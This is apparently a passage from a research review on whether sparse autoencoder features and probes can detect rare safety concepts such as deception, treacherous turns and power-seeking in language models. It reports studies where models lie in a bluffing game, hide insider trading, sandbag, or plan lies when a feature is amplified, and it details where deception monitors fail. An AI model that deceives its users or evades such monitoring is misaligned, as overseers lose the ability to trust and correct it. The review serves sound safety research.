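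The blocklist flagged 9.3% of the main training data, 500 billion tokens of web text, and 7.9% of a smaller, higher-quality set that the models saw later. Tice and colleagues designed the list to catch all 230 documents they had labeled as showing AIs or other non-human minds in conflict with people, while flagging less than 10% of the data. They say they accepted many false matches in order to miss as little as possible, so these figures don't measure how much of the text is about dangerous AI. The flagged documents were mostly about science, software, biology and ecology, and military or government matters. One was a news story about a public meeting on the Defense Department's use of AI, which mentions a robot that looks for land mines.

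The 9.3% is therefore a plausible upper limit on the share of text about misbehaving AIs. The true share is probably much lower, and could be a tenth or a thousandth of that figure.

The only frequency that Tice and colleagues know precisely is that of the synthetic documents they added to the training text. They trained one version of their model on the unfiltered text plus 5 billion tokens of documents in which AIs choose a harmful action, which made up about 1% of its training text. They then asked the models to choose between a safe and a harmful action in thousands of short scenarios. On questions that matched the subjects of the synthetic documents, the model that had read them chose the harmful action 51% of the time, compared with 45% for the model trained on unfiltered text alone and 31% for the model trained on filtered text. On questions that the synthetic documents did not cover,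 the rate was 40% with or without them, and 22% for the model trained on filtered text.

This is good evidence that text about AI affects how a model answers when told that it is an AI, but weaker evidence about stories of scheming in particular, because the filter removed a tenth of the corpus along with them. The experiment measured the models' answers, not their activations, so it does not show how strongly or how often the models represented a scheming AI.

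### Lying and manipulation

None of these groups counted lying or manipulation, and there seems to be no published count of either in any pretraining corpus. This is surprising because both sides of the debate about rare features usually use deception as their example.

Some of the categories overlap with deception. Mendu and colleagues include detailed guides to financial fraud under illegal activities. Hacking made up about 33% of the toxic pages in that category and smuggling about 47%, so fraud and everything else made up the remaining fifth, or less than 0.2% of FineWeb pages. Their ideological harm category includes health disinformation, but people who post false claims about vaccines often believe them and so aren't lying. Maini and colleagues list "voter deception" under elections and "scandalous lie" under defamation. They also name deception as one of the subjects of the harmful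 requests in their synthetic refusal dialogues, but it is not among the 14 categories they counted.

Keyword searches would work badly here, because "lie" can also mean to recline, and "manipulation" is as likely to refer to data or a patient's spine. A scene in which a husband lies about why he was late may contain no suspicious word at all. A language model that reads whole passages would do better, and the prompt that Mendu and colleagues ran over 3 million pages shows that this is affordable at scale. The model would have to separate text that describes deception from text that deceives. The distinction between topical and toxic pages is a start, since an article about phishing is topical and a phishing email is toxic. But a well-written fake review looks like a real one, so reading a corpus won't identify all of its deceptive text.

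Even a good classifier would find few examples of narrow kinds of deception. A subject that appears on one page in a million would turn up about three times in a sample of 3 million pages, which is enough for only a rough estimate. Finding ten examples of a subject that appears once in a billion tokens would require classifying about 10 billion tokens.

### From frequency to dictionary size

We can use these counts and the noun rule to estimate how large a dictionary must be to have about an even chance of containing a feature for a given subject. To convert the page counts into frequencies per token, we assume that a page has 1,000 tokens and that a page about a subject mentions it once. The second assumption is cautious, because a page about violence usually mentions violence many times.

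| Subject | Basis for the frequency | Approximate frequency | Alive features needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm of any kind, discussed neutrally | 10.6% of FineWeb pages | One in 10,000 tokens | 10,000 |
| Promotion of hate or violence | 0.3% of FineWeb pages | One in 330,000 tokens | 330,000 |
| AIs that deceive their makers | Assumed to be a thousandth of the 9.3% that the blocklist flagged | One in 11 million tokens | 11 million |
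| A specific hazardous fact | Assumed | One in a billion tokens | 1 billion |

Frequency is not an obstacle for the subjects in the first two rows. Even the smallest of the three Claude 3 Sonnet dictionaries, with about a million alive features, has several times as many as it would need. It would still have enough if only a third of the pages about hate or violence contained the relevant idea, since the requirement would then rise to about a million.

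In the row about deceptive AIs, the implied dictionary size depends on how much of the flagged text is about AIs that deceive their makers, which nobody has measured. If a thousandth of it is, the concept is at the limit of the largest of the three dictionaries. If a tenth is, the concept's frequency is about one in 110,000 tokens, and a dictionary a hundred times smaller would be enough. We can't estimate the share from the treacherous-turn feature in Claude 3 Sonnet, because that feature is also active on betrayals that involve no AI.

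The last row supports the dark matter argument. For a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens, Templeton and colleagues expect to need on the order of a billion alive features, about 83 times as many as their largest dictionary has. If 65% of the features were dead again, the full dictionary would need nearly 3 billion. If learning each feature takes a fixed number of examples, the training text must grow in proportion to the number of features, and the training compute grows with the product of the two. A dictionary 83 times larger would then take about 7,000 times as much compute to train.

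The estimate of a billion could be wrong by a large factor because it extrapolates far beyond any measured dictionary. The simulations by Michaud and colleagues used frequencies proportional to 1/i^1.5, which fall faster than under Zipf's law. If real concepts followed that law from the present threshold onward, a dictionary would need only about 230 million alive features, because it would have fewer concepts of intermediate frequency to cover first. If dictionaries instead underrepresented rare concepts as strongly as the artificial dictionary that Song and colleagues trained, one would need about 6 billion. The three measured dictionaries fit the simple rule better than either alternative, but they provide little evidence about concepts a hundred times rarer.

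All of these estimates assume a dictionary trained on ordinary text. A researcher worried about one hazardous fact could collect or write passages about it until it appears once in 10,000 tokens of the dictionary's training text instead of once in a billion. If frequency in that text determines the dictionary size needed, a modest dictionary would then be enough. The success of the chat-log dictionary in the refusal experiment supports this, but the model in that experiment clearly represented harmful requests. If a concept is so rare in the model's own training data that the model never learned a direction for it, more passages will not help the dictionary find one. The 500 billion tokens that Tice and colleagues used would contain about 500 mentions of a fact that occurs once in a billion tokens, and whether a model learns a fact from so few mentions is a separate question.

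### Why abstract concepts may not follow the noun rule

The noun experiment used concepts whose names are a good guide to when they are present. Most safety concepts don't have such names. There are reasons to expect that an abstract concept needs a smaller dictionary than word counts imply, but also that no dictionary will represent it with a single feature.

One reason for a smaller dictionary is that people express an abstract concept far more often than they name it. Templeton and colleagues found a feature in their smallest dictionary that responds to mistakes in computer code, including misspelled variable names in Python, C and Scheme, division by zero and invalid input, but not to spelling mistakes in English prose. A search for the word "bug" would have missed nearly all of these cases. Deception is probably similar, since stories and court reports are full of people who mislead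 others without the narrator saying so. It could then be many times more common than a count of words such as "deceive" would suggest.

A concept can also be active for much longer than its name. "Zinc" takes up a token or two, but a scene in which a salesman cheats a widow may go on for 500 tokens, and the model may represent the deception on many of them. Dictionary training rewards this. When a dictionary lacks a feature, the squared error on each token where the feature should be active is roughly the square of its strength. The total cost of leaving it out therefore depends on

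activation density × average squared strength

and not on the number of times that someone mentions the concept. A feature that is active on 50 tokens per scene costs 50 times as much to omit as one that is active on a single token, and a feature that is twice as strong can be four times rarer and still cost the same. The four categories of nouns may share a threshold because names of cities, foods, animals and elements are active for similarly short stretches and at similar strengths. Nobody has checked whether this holds for abstract concepts.

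On the other hand, an abstract concept is more likely to split into several features. Around a feature for inner conflict in Claude 3 Sonnet, Templeton and colleagues found related features for balancing tradeoffs, for opposing principles and legal conflict, and for emotional struggle, reluctance and guilt. Deception might split in the same way, into features for fraud, infidelity, spying and bluffing at cards, with perhaps none that covers them all. Each of these would be rarer than deception as a whole. The rule might then correctly predict when the dictionary gains a feature for infidelity, without predicting when, or whether, it gains one for deception in general.

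The coverage test would not reveal this problem, because its raters accepted features that matched only part of a concept. A dictionary with a feature for infidelity would count as covering deception, even though that feature would probably be inactive when a coding assistant falsely claims to have run tests. For abstract concepts, a better test would use many varied examples and measure how many activate at least one relevant feature.

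The test also depends on a single token. By the end of "The physicist Richard Feynman", the model has enough information to identify the person. But recognizing a lie often requires comparing what a character says with what the text revealed pages earlier, and a five-word phrase can't contain both. The model might represent the lie when the character speaks, when someone later discovers it, or through a combination of features for what the character knows and what he says. In the last case, a larger dictionary would split those features into finer ones without ever adding a feature for the lie itself.

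Word counts help little in estimating how often a model has a particular intention. The relevant frequency is the share of tokens in the model's own conversations on which the intention is active. Suppose a model tries to mislead its user in one conversation in 10,000, conversations average 1,000 tokens, and the intention is active on ten tokens each time. Its activation density is then one in a million tokens. If the noun rule carried over, a dictionary with about a million alive features would have an even chance of including the intention, provided researchers trained the dictionary on those conversations. All three numbers are assumptions, and replacing them with measurements would require knowing how often the model misleads its users, which is what researchers wanted to learn from the dictionary.

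## Safety features found in sparse dictionaries

Judging by the word counts, even a small dictionary should have features for subjects as common as violence, and only a very large one should have features for subjects people seldom write about. We can check this prediction against the safety features that several groups have published, but those lists also depend on where the researchers looked and what text they trained the dictionaries on.

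### Safety features in Claude 3 Sonnet

Templeton and colleagues listed about 90 features that they considered potentially relevant to safety, with short descriptions that Claude mostly wrote. About three-quarters come from their largest dictionary, and the rest come from the smallest. The table gives examples, including some that they discussed separately:

| Subject | Smallest dictionary (about 1 million features) | Largest dictionary (about 34 million features) |
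|---|---|---|
| Software | Unsafe code, errors in code, phishing | Backdoors |
| Flattery | Sycophantic praise | Sarcastic praise |
| Deception | Secrecy, betrayal, seeming harmless but being dangerous | Manipulation, treacherous turns, biding time, people who deceive others |
| Power | Villains' plots to take over the world, political revolution | Desire to seize power, world domination |
| Weapons | Biological weapons, steps in building a nuclear weapon | Biological weapons, making viruses more transmissible, nerve agents |
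| Crime | Making weapons or drugs, planning terrorist attacks | Scam emails, making illegal drugs, bomb-making |
| Dangerous AI | None listed | Self-improving AI, AI that revolts against humanity |

Templeton and colleagues reported where they found each feature, but they did not report looking for treacherous turns or scam emails in the smallest dictionary and failing to find them. The right-hand column therefore does not show which concepts are too rare for that dictionary.

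The columns seem to partly reflect where the researchers searched. Biological weapons appear in both columns. Betrayal is in the left column and the general feature for people who deceive others is in the right, although deception is presumably at least as common as betrayal, since most betrayals involve deception. None of the features comes from the middle dictionary. If the researchers had recorded the smallest dictionary that contained each concept, we would expect at least a few concepts to be too rare for the smallest dictionary but common enough for the middle one.

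### How the researchers searched

There are millions of features, too many to read through, so Templeton and colleagues usually wrote a prompt about the concept they wanted and looked at which features were most active. This also turns up features for incidental details. On the last word of "The Golden Gate Bridge", for example, one of the five most active features was for the word "bridge" in several languages. So they often used sets of prompts and kept only the features that were active on every prompt about the concept and inactive on contrasting ones. Claude sometimes wrote the prompts, including a set about AIs pretending to be good.

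To find the unsafe-code feature, the researchers trained a linear classifier on feature activations to separate secure programs from vulnerable ones. They also looked at features whose directions were close to one they had already found, and traced the model's answers back to the features that contributed to them. For example, when a user asks how to make methamphetamine and Claude is about to reply that it "cannot" help, the feature that contributes most to that word is a general harm feature, which is active on text about drugs, credit-card theft, violence and abuse.

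Nearly all of these searches started from a concept someone already had in mind, and the list includes only the successes, so it can't be used to estimate what share of safety concepts the dictionaries cover. In the noun experiment, researchers could measure that share for cities and elements because they chose the concepts first and then checked each dictionary for all of them. Someone could do the same with 200 safety concepts, which would also show whether the concepts in the right-hand column are missing from the smaller dictionaries.

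### What the list contains

Almost every feature on the list is a topic concept. The passages that most strongly activate the feature for biding time include one about a man who hides his wish for revenge for nearly ten years. Another feature, for people who pretend to do things or lie about what they have done, sounds close to the coding assistant that falsely claims to have run tests, but the list doesn't show whether this feature is active when the model itself does this.

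The five features listed under situational awareness all come from the smallest dictionary. They concern situations that people find themselves in, such as spying on someone or suddenly feeling uneasy, and none is for recognizing a test. The features closest to hazardous facts are for general subjects, such as modifying viruses to spread more easily, and none seems to be for a particular modification.

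The list helps estimate how large a dictionary needs to be to include a feature for AIs that deceive their makers, which the word counts left open. The largest dictionary has eleven listed features for dangerous AI in general, including one for an AI that becomes sentient and revolts and one for the computer game *Universal Paperclips*. If dangerous AI were near the limit of what this dictionary can include, we would expect one feature or none. People therefore probably write about it often enough for the dictionary to divide it into finer subjects. None of the eleven features is for AIs that deceive their makers, so that narrower concept could still be near the limit.

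### Changing a feature's strength

Templeton and colleagues tested whether the features affect the model's behavior by fixing one feature at a time at an artificially high strength and reading the model's answers. With the unsafe-code feature at five times its highest observed strength, Claude wrote a C program with a buffer overflow, a bug that lets data spill past the memory set aside for it. The backdoor feature made it write a program that opened a network port and sent the user's input there. With the secrecy feature at five times its highest observed strength, Claude planned in its scratchpad to lie to the user.

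These tests are good evidence that the directions influence the model's behavior, but weak evidence about how it behaves normally, because the researchers typically had to push a feature beyond its natural range to get an interesting result. The researchers suspect they had to do this because they changed one feature at a time, when several related features would normally be active together.

They also compared seven features with a method that needs no dictionary. For each concept, they found a direction by subtracting the activations on examples without the concept from those on one or two examples with it. For two concepts, this direction steered the model about as well as the feature did. For the other five, including secrecy, sycophancy and self-improving AI, only the feature worked. The researchers acknowledge that this advantage might disappear with more examples, but it matters for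 rare concepts because examples of them are hard to find.

Templeton and colleagues wrote that many of the features are plausibly useful for safety, but that their work does not show that any of them is. They also did not think that finding the features should change anyone's view of how dangerous the model is.

### A dictionary trained on harmful text

Weng, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Safe-SAIL*, call safety "a low-frequency concept domain". They studied Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small chat model from Alibaba, to find which settings give a dictionary the most safety features. The model computes 2,048 numbers per token at each layer, and each dictionary had ten times as many features (20,480). They trained the dictionaries on questions and answers about pornography, politics, violence and terrorism.

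The safety features were found using pairs of queries that differed in one concept. For instance, one query describes a thin girl in revealing clothes, and its partner describes her in modest clothes. A feature qualified if it was active on more than a fifth of the queries with the concept, and if more than three-quarters of the queries that activated it had the concept. A reasoning model then wrote an explanation of each feature. The published collection contains explanations for 1,758 features.

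The number of safety features depended heavily on how many features the dictionary could use on each token. Weng and colleagues compared several settings on the output of one part of layer 17, near the middle of the model:

| Features active on each token | Average activation density | Safety features found |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.1% | 366 |
| 200 | 1.0% | 1,160 |
| 500 | 2.4% | 775 |
| 1,000 | 4.9% | 264 |
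| 2,000 | 9.8% | 0 |

They attribute the decline after 200 to the rarity of safety concepts. On their account, these concepts occupy a small region of activation space, and a dictionary that uses more features per token spreads its directions more evenly, leaving fewer for that region. They reproduced the pattern in a simulation with 40 features, where they multiplied the errors on "safety" data by 0.1 to imitate rarity. The simulation shows that rarity could produce the pattern, but it assumes that safety concepts are rare.

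A simpler explanation for at least part of the decline is that the features are active too often. With 2,000 features active on each token, the average feature is active on about a tenth of all tokens. If its activity were scattered at random, it would almost certainly be active in any 100-token query, with or without the concept. About half of the queries that activate it would contain the concept, well short of the required three-quarters. Features for cooking or football would fail the same test. This calculation is rough, because real features aren't active at random, but it means the decline need not have anything to do with safety.

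The study by Weng and colleagues provides little evidence that safety concepts are rare. They chose training text in which these subjects were common, did not measure how often the concepts occur in ordinary text or in ordinary use of the model, and did not train a comparison dictionary on general text. They did show that a dictionary of only 20,480 features can have more than a thousand for harmful subjects if it is trained on enough text about them. This fits the view that what matters is how often a concept occurs in the dictionary's own training text.

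Politics is an especially poor example of a rare subject, because it is common in the news and the smallest Claude 3 Sonnet dictionary already has features for criticism of left-wing and right-wing politics. One of the politics queries is a programming question from a member of the Church of Almighty God, a religious group that China bans, and its paired query is from a Baptist. So the domain partly reflects what a Chinese company has to moderate. The collection does not include deceptive alignment, in which a model only pretends to share its developers' aims, but Weng and colleagues mention it as a possible extension.

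Some of the 1,758 features may also be fragments rather than distinct concepts. One guess, in the discussion under *SAEs are highly dataset dependent*, is that a dictionary trained on narrow text, with few concepts to learn, would use its spare room for niche combinations of them. The explanations were also least accurate at 200 active features, where the count was highest. The correlation between the activity predicted from an explanation and the actual activity averaged 0.29 there, compared with 0.37 at 20 active features.

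### Specialized dictionaries for rare subjects

Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2024), in *Decoding Dark Matter*, deliberately used enriched text to find rare features without building a dictionary of a billion features. They started with an ordinary dictionary and a small sample of text on the chosen subject, searched the model's training data for similar passages, and continued training the dictionary on those.

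Their main experiment was on physics, using Google's Gemma 2B. They used a 9,200-token sample of physics papers to retrieve 13.9 million tokens of related web text, then specialized a dictionary of 16,384 features on that text. For comparison, they gave the same dictionary more training on general web text. For each word in a collection of physics papers, they then checked whether any feature strongly pushed the model toward that word. The specialized dictionary had features for considerably more of the rarest words, many of them physics terms. They found similar results for toxic text.

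The retrieval method mattered. Retrieving text by shared keywords worked reasonably well for physics papers, which resembled the sample, but much worse for physics questions and answers. Training repeatedly on the sample had a similar effect. A dictionary specialized in deception could fail in the same way. If the sample came from crime novels, the dictionary might learn what crime novels look like and have no useful features for detecting a coding assistant's false report.

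Muhamed and colleagues also changed the training objective, to give rare concepts more weight. They replaced the average error with

(1/t) × log(average of e^(t × error))

where t sets how much weight the largest errors get. When t is close to zero this is the ordinary average, and when t is very large it is close to the single largest error. Suppose nine tokens have an error of 1 and a tenth, the only one with a rare concept, has an error of 5. The ordinary average is 1.4. With t = 2 the formula gives about 3.9, so training has a much stronger reason to fix the tenth token.

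In a tiny model trained on children's stories, this objective reduced the largest errors but slightly raised the average error. In the physics dictionary, it further increased the coverage of rare words and made explanations of the features better at predicting when the features would be active. The resulting features are broader, however. Muhamed and colleagues recommend them for detecting concepts and consider ordinary features better for precisely controlling a model, so the broader kind would probably suit a safety monitor better.

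In another test, a classifier learned to rely on gender because it was trained to distinguish professors from nurses using only male professors and female nurses. The researchers deleted the features that carried gender and measured accuracy on each of the four combinations of gender and profession, such as male nurses. The lowest accuracy among the four was 76.0% with an ordinary dictionary and 88.5% with a specialized one. When they retrained the classifier after the deletion, these figures were 89.0% and 89.5%, so most of the specialized dictionary's advantage disappeared.

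These results support part of the dark matter argument, since ordinary dictionaries miss rare vocabulary that the model has evidently learned. They provide very little evidence about deception. Muhamed and colleagues name detecting deception as a possible use but did not test it. A test would require clear examples of a model deceiving strategically, which researchers lack. Stories about liars are easy to collect, but using them would probably produce more topic features.

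### Conversations and web text

The refusal experiment is a more direct comparison because its two dictionaries differed only in the text they were trained on. According to *SAEs are highly dataset dependent*, the web-trained dictionary also had worse features for steering the small Qwen model than the chat-trained dictionary did. The best refusal-related feature in the web-trained dictionary steered the model less effectively than the refusal direction.

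Smith and colleagues made the comparison that comes closest to a replication on a larger model. Further training on chat data closed only about half the gap between dictionary features and a linear probe for harmful intent, so the training text seems to explain only some of what a dictionary misses.

This matters for the Claude 3 Sonnet list because Templeton and colleagues trained their dictionaries on text with no conversations in the model's chat format, and collected each feature's example passages from web text. Some features were still active on many kinds of chat prompts, including one for chatbots and one for dialogue and assistants. But these dictionaries had little chance to learn a concept that exists mainly in the model's own conversations. The list has no features for the model's own intentions, but we would expect that whether or not Claude represents them.

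### A feature may miss most of its concept

A feature with the right label may still be inactive on most relevant text. Anthropic tested the sensitivity of three features from the Claude 3 Sonnet dictionaries for which it had enough relevant passages: brain science, transit infrastructure and popular tourist attractions. The researchers checked whether each feature was active on any token of the passages that Claude had rated 9 or 10 out of 10 for relevance.

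All three features were inactive on most of the highly relevant passages. The brain-science feature was inactive on a passage Claude rated 10, about the proteins that stop nerve fibers from growing through a scar. The transit feature was inactive on a discussion of city ring roads and tunnel-boring machines, and the tourism feature on a description of Angkor Wat. Poor ratings probably don't explain this inactivity, because different versions of Claude gave similar ratings and people who spot-checked them agreed.

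The team then searched the dictionaries for the features that responded to the most relevant passages. For tourism, they found a feature for the history of tourist attractions that was active on every highly relevant passage. The best feature for brain science was one for experimental methods in studies of people, which is often active on text unrelated to the brain. The best one for transit was hard to interpret. A feature that responds to nearly everything will also respond to nearly every relevant passage, so a high response rate is useful only if the feature is also specific.

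Groups of features accounted for more examples of a concept than single features did. For instance, where the brain-science feature was inactive, the team sometimes found another feature active near the word "brain". But they could not account for every clear example of a concept with interpretable features, and they mention dark matter as one possible reason.

None of these concepts was a safety concept, so we can only guess how features for betrayal or manipulation would do. They might do worse, because a story can involve betrayal for pages without a characteristic word. In one small example from a harmful subject, Weng and colleagues asked Qwen about the main function of 20 pornographic websites and tracked three features related to such sites. For OnlyFans, Qwen gave the right kind of answer with high confidence while the three features were barely active, so a monitor that relied on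 them would have missed information the model had.

A feature's sensitivity also affects any measurement of how rare its concept is. If manipulation is present on one token in 10,000, and the feature labeled "manipulation" responds to a tenth of those tokens and no others, its activation density is one in 100,000. A researcher who took that density as the concept's frequency would underestimate the frequency by a factor of ten.

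### How much depends on chance

A second training run on the same text can change most of a dictionary. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) compared dictionaries that differed only in their random starting point. With about 131,000 features on one part of Llama 3 8B, an open model from Meta, only 30% of the features were shared between runs. The older design, which uses a sparsity penalty, was more stable than the newer one, which fixes the number of active features. The Claude 3 Sonnet dictionaries use the older design and the *Safe-SAIL* dictionaries use the newer one, so a second run would probably change the *Safe-SAIL* list more.

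Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested whether sparse dictionaries recover known features. They created artificial activations from 3,200 features whose frequencies ranged from about one in 16 to one in 316,000, spread evenly on a logarithmic scale. They trained four designs of dictionary on these activations, each with 3,200 features, enough to represent every real one. Three recovered only 7 to 9% of the real features, nearly all of them among the most common. The fourth, which fixes the number of active features on each token, recovered 43%. All four explained about 71% of the variance in the activations, so this common quality score did not distinguish them.

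Under the noun rule, a dictionary with 3,200 alive features should include concepts down to a frequency of about one in 3,200, which in this experiment would be just over half of the features. The best design came fairly close. If the other three found only the most common features, their limit was around one in 35. The artificial activations were unusually crowded, with about 20 features active at once in only 100 numbers, and the Claude 3 Sonnet dictionaries used a design not among the four. Still, the result suggests that the noun rule does not hold for every dictionary, and that the dictionary sizes it implies for rare safety concepts could be much too small.

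Korznikov and colleagues also tested whether dictionaries trained on a real model, Gemma 2 2B, beat partly random ones. Each dictionary had 73,728 features. In one baseline, each feature kept a random direction throughout training. In another, the weights that determine which text activates each feature stayed random. In a third, the directions could change but had to stay close to their random starting points.

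The third baseline came close to the fully trained dictionaries. A language model wrote a description of each feature, and a second model used the description to guess which passages would activate the feature. The guesses were right 88% of the time for this baseline and 90% for the trained dictionary. The baseline also matched or beat the trained dictionary in a test of editing facts, such as changing the country that the model associates with Paris without changing the language. Even the dictionary with random directions matched the trained one in some tests that used a single feature to recognize a concept, such as the language of a text or the sentiment of a review. Some of its tens of thousands of features will match a given concept by chance.

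The third baseline is less random than it sounds, however. Its directions had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their starting points, where 1 means identical and 0 means perpendicular. That limit leaves a lot of room to learn, because in this model's 2,304 dimensions, a direction that starts out perpendicular to a useful target can still reach a similarity of 0.6 with it. The two stricter baselines were clearly worse at rebuilding the activations, accounting for 58% and 60% of the variance, compared with 85% for a trained dictionary. Korznikov and colleagues present their findings as a criticism of how researchers evaluate dictionaries, not of dictionaries in general.

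The safety lists remain good evidence that models represent the common safety topics. If a direction reliably responds to passages about betrayal, then the activations contain information about betrayal, even if the direction was partly an accident of training. The lists are weaker evidence that the model itself uses "treacherous turn" as a unit, since a partly random dictionary might also contain a feature that deserves the label. Nobody seems to have checked whether this happens for a safety concept. A partly random direction may also be active on different tokens from the model's own representation, so its activation density could be a poor measure of how often the model represents the concept.

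## Tests of whether deception features respond when the model itself deceives

The published lists show that dictionaries contain features for lying as a subject. A monitor for deceptive models, however, has to respond when the model itself misleads the person it is talking to. The common-topic argument covers this case only if a model that lies reuses what it learned from stories about liars. Several groups have tested this by getting models to say false things and examining their activations.

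Suppose a chatbot summarizes a news report about an accountant who falsely claimed to have checked every invoice. The conversation is about lying, but nobody in it is lying. If the user asks for a short story about the accountant, the chatbot writes the false claim itself, but the user knows that a character is making it. If the user asks the chatbot to check some invoices, and it skips half of them but reports that it checked them all, the chatbot itself may be lying. "I checked every invoice" could appear in all three conversations, but a deception monitor should flag only the third.

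### How to interpret a detector that fails

The simplest detector is one dictionary feature whose label mentions deception. A researcher can also train a linear probe on all of the dictionary's features together, which finds its own combination of them and ignores the labels. Or the researcher can skip the dictionary and train the probe directly on the model's activations. Comparing these detectors on the same lies helps to locate a failure:

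| Result | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| A labeled feature fails, but a probe on all the dictionary's features works | The dictionary kept the information, but the label is wrong or several features share the concept |
| A probe on the dictionary's features fails, but a probe on the activations works | The dictionary lost the information |
| Both probes fail on a new kind of lie, but work after training on examples of it | The information is in the activations, but the original examples taught the probes something else |
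| Both probes fail even after training on the same kind of lie | The model may not represent the concept, a weighted sum may be unable to extract it from that layer, or the examples may have the wrong labels |

In Google DeepMind's harmful-intent experiment, a probe on the activations far outperformed the best single dictionary feature, a gap similar to those in the first two rows. However, that experiment tested for the user's intent, which the prompt usually reveals, while the text may contain no sign that the model itself is lying.

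A dictionary can miss a concept that isn't rare. In a second version of their test with artificial activations, Korznikov and colleagues made all 3,200 features equally common, each active in one example out of 160. Three of the four dictionary designs still recovered almost none of the features (one found only 3), while the fourth recovered 99.9%.

Most studies of lie detection report AUROC, the chance that the detector ranks a randomly chosen lie above a randomly chosen honest response. Guessing gives 0.5, and a detector that scores below 0.5 tends to rank honest responses above lies. A detector with a high AUROC can still miss many lies when few false alarms are allowed. If the scores of lies and of honest responses follow bell curves of equal width, a detector with an AUROC of 0.95 catches only half of the lies at a threshold that flags 1% of honest responses. With an AUROC of 0.7, it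 catches about 6%.

### Labeled features in a bluffing game

In *The Secret Agenda*, DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues (2025) adapted the party game Secret Hitler so that lying is the obvious way to win. Five players are secretly divided between two parties, and the model leads the smaller one, which wins if the others elect the model president. The model receives a transcript of five finished rounds and the start of a sixth, in which most of the players have nominated it and two of them ask which party it belongs to. An honest answer would probably lose the game. The rules forbid lying in speeches, but nobody enforces them.

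All 38 models the team tested lied at least once. The team ran between 2 and 30 trials per model, so the rates are rough. Grok 3 lied least often, in 2 of 10 trials.

The researchers tested whether the lies activated deception features in one of Google's Gemma 2 models, using a public dictionary of about 16,000 features. They searched the features' automatically written labels for words such as "deception" and "dishonesty" and recorded whether the matching features were active. The features labeled as about deception and betrayal, deception and manipulation, falsehoods in political speech, and misinformation in the news were inactive during most of the lies. Only a feature for secrecy in interactions was reliably active.

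We would expect this if the features represent lying as a topic. A passage about a politician's falsehoods discusses lying, whereas a speech in which a player falsely claims to be a Liberal does not mention it. The label "deception" could accurately describe the passages that activate a feature most strongly and still be a poor guide to when a model lies.

The same features were also mostly inactive on selected transcripts from an earlier experiment, in which GPT-4 played a stock trader and hid from its manager that it had used an illegal tip. Gemma was reading another model's lie, so its own intentions can't explain the result. The features seem to miss lies in general, much as the brain-science feature in Claude 3 Sonnet missed most passages about the brain. The experiment therefore can't show whether Gemma represents its own lies differently from others' lies.

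The secrecy feature may not detect lies either. Every player in the game has a secret role, and the transcript is full of accusations about hidden loyalties, so the feature could be active whether or not the model is lying. A good control would make the model a Liberal, so that its statement "I am a Liberal" is true. If the feature was active only when the statement was false, with the same game and wording, that would be much stronger evidence that it responds to deception.

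### Turning deception features up and down

DeLeeuw and colleagues also tested whether changing the features would stop the lies. They used Llama 3.3 70B, a larger open model from Meta, and an online tool that can set a dictionary feature anywhere from -1 (suppressed) to +1 (maximum). They chose more than 100 features by hand, including ones for dishonesty, scheming and identity. They also replaced the game's political parties with snails and slugs, and made the model the leader of the slugs.

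Neither suppressing the feature for tactical deception nor raising it to the maximum stopped the model from claiming that it was a snail. The same method worked on simpler concepts. For example, changing a feature for bananas stopped the model from mentioning them.

The team found three exceptions. Suppressing three features at once occasionally prevented the lie, but made the model's answers much less coherent. Raising a feature for articles and linking words in formal declarations produced guilty admissions that read like public apologies. Raising a feature for people who fall for tricks made the model lie on prompts where it otherwise would not.

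The last exception is some evidence for reuse, because a feature that appears to be about a topic changed whether the model lied. Similarly, in the earlier result, a secrecy feature at an artificially high strength made Claude 3 Sonnet plan to lie to its user. Both experiments show that such a feature can cause lying when researchers force it to be strongly active, but not that ordinary lies depend on it. The failure to stop the lies in the game suggests that those lies didn't depend on it.

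The model could also claim to be a snail for reasons that have little to do with deception, since its instructions tell it to play ruthlessly to win and two players have just demanded to know whether it is a snail or a slug. DeLeeuw and colleagues acknowledge that the instruction to play ruthlessly prevents them from drawing conclusions about spontaneous deception. They also suggest that lying may be so closely tied to playing the game that suppressing one disrupts the other. If so, the incoherent answers might have come from a successful intervention on lying. Incoherent answers would also be expected if deception consists of ordinary concepts, but almost any heavy-handed change to a model's activations would produce them too.

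### Features that separate trading from refusing

In another experiment, DeLeeuw and colleagues ignored the labels and looked for any features whose activity differed between two kinds of response. They wrote 149 prompts based on the stock-trader scenario and gave them to a Llama model with 70 billion parameters. The model refused most of the prompts and carried out the trade in a smaller number. For each feature in two dictionaries of about 65,000 features, the researchers calculated

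|average activity when the model trades − average activity when it refuses|

and kept the features with the largest values. The two kinds of response formed visibly separate groups in plots based on feature activity. DeLeeuw and colleagues conclude that features without labels can carry a useful signal about deceptive behavior even where labeled features fail.

The features with the largest differences suggest that the two groups of responses differ in subject matter rather than in deception. They include features for quantity fields in structured data, securities regulation, financial transactions and computer code that executes trades. A response that places an order contains a quantity, and a refusal is likely to mention regulation. In the original scenario, the lie comes later, when the manager asks whether the trader had inside information, so a model that trades and then confesses would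 still fall into the trading group. With 65,000 features and only 149 responses, some features would also differ between the groups by chance. Neither problem is specific to dictionaries, and a probe trained on these responses would probably also have learned to recognize orders.

### Moving a probe from one kind of lie to another

A probe that works on the lies in its training examples may have learned something that only those examples share, so researchers also test it on other kinds of lies. *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (Yoo and Skapars, 2026) did this with datasets that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues had used for their deception probes. Yoo and Skapars trained a probe on role-play scenarios in which Llama 3.1 8B sometimes lies, averaging the activations over each response. GPT-4o labeled the responses as honest, deceptive or ambiguous, and they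 discarded the ambiguous ones.

The probe had an AUROC of 0.71 on the stock trader's reports to the manager and 0.87 on a second dataset from the same scenario. On sandbagging, where a model deliberately does badly on a test, its AUROC was 0.61, not much better than guessing. Probes trained on the target datasets reached 0.87 to 0.95. The activations therefore contained information that separated the honest responses from the deceptive ones, but the first probe, trained on role-play, had learned to detect something else.

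Yoo and Skapars then looked for a smaller set of directions that would transfer better. They calculated the 100 directions along which the role-play activations varied most and added them to the probe one at a time, each time choosing the one that most improved its score on the target data. With 8 to 15 directions, the probe nearly matched one trained on the target data. Its AUROC rose from 0.71 to 0.93 on the trader's reports and from 0.61 to 0.83 on sandbagging.

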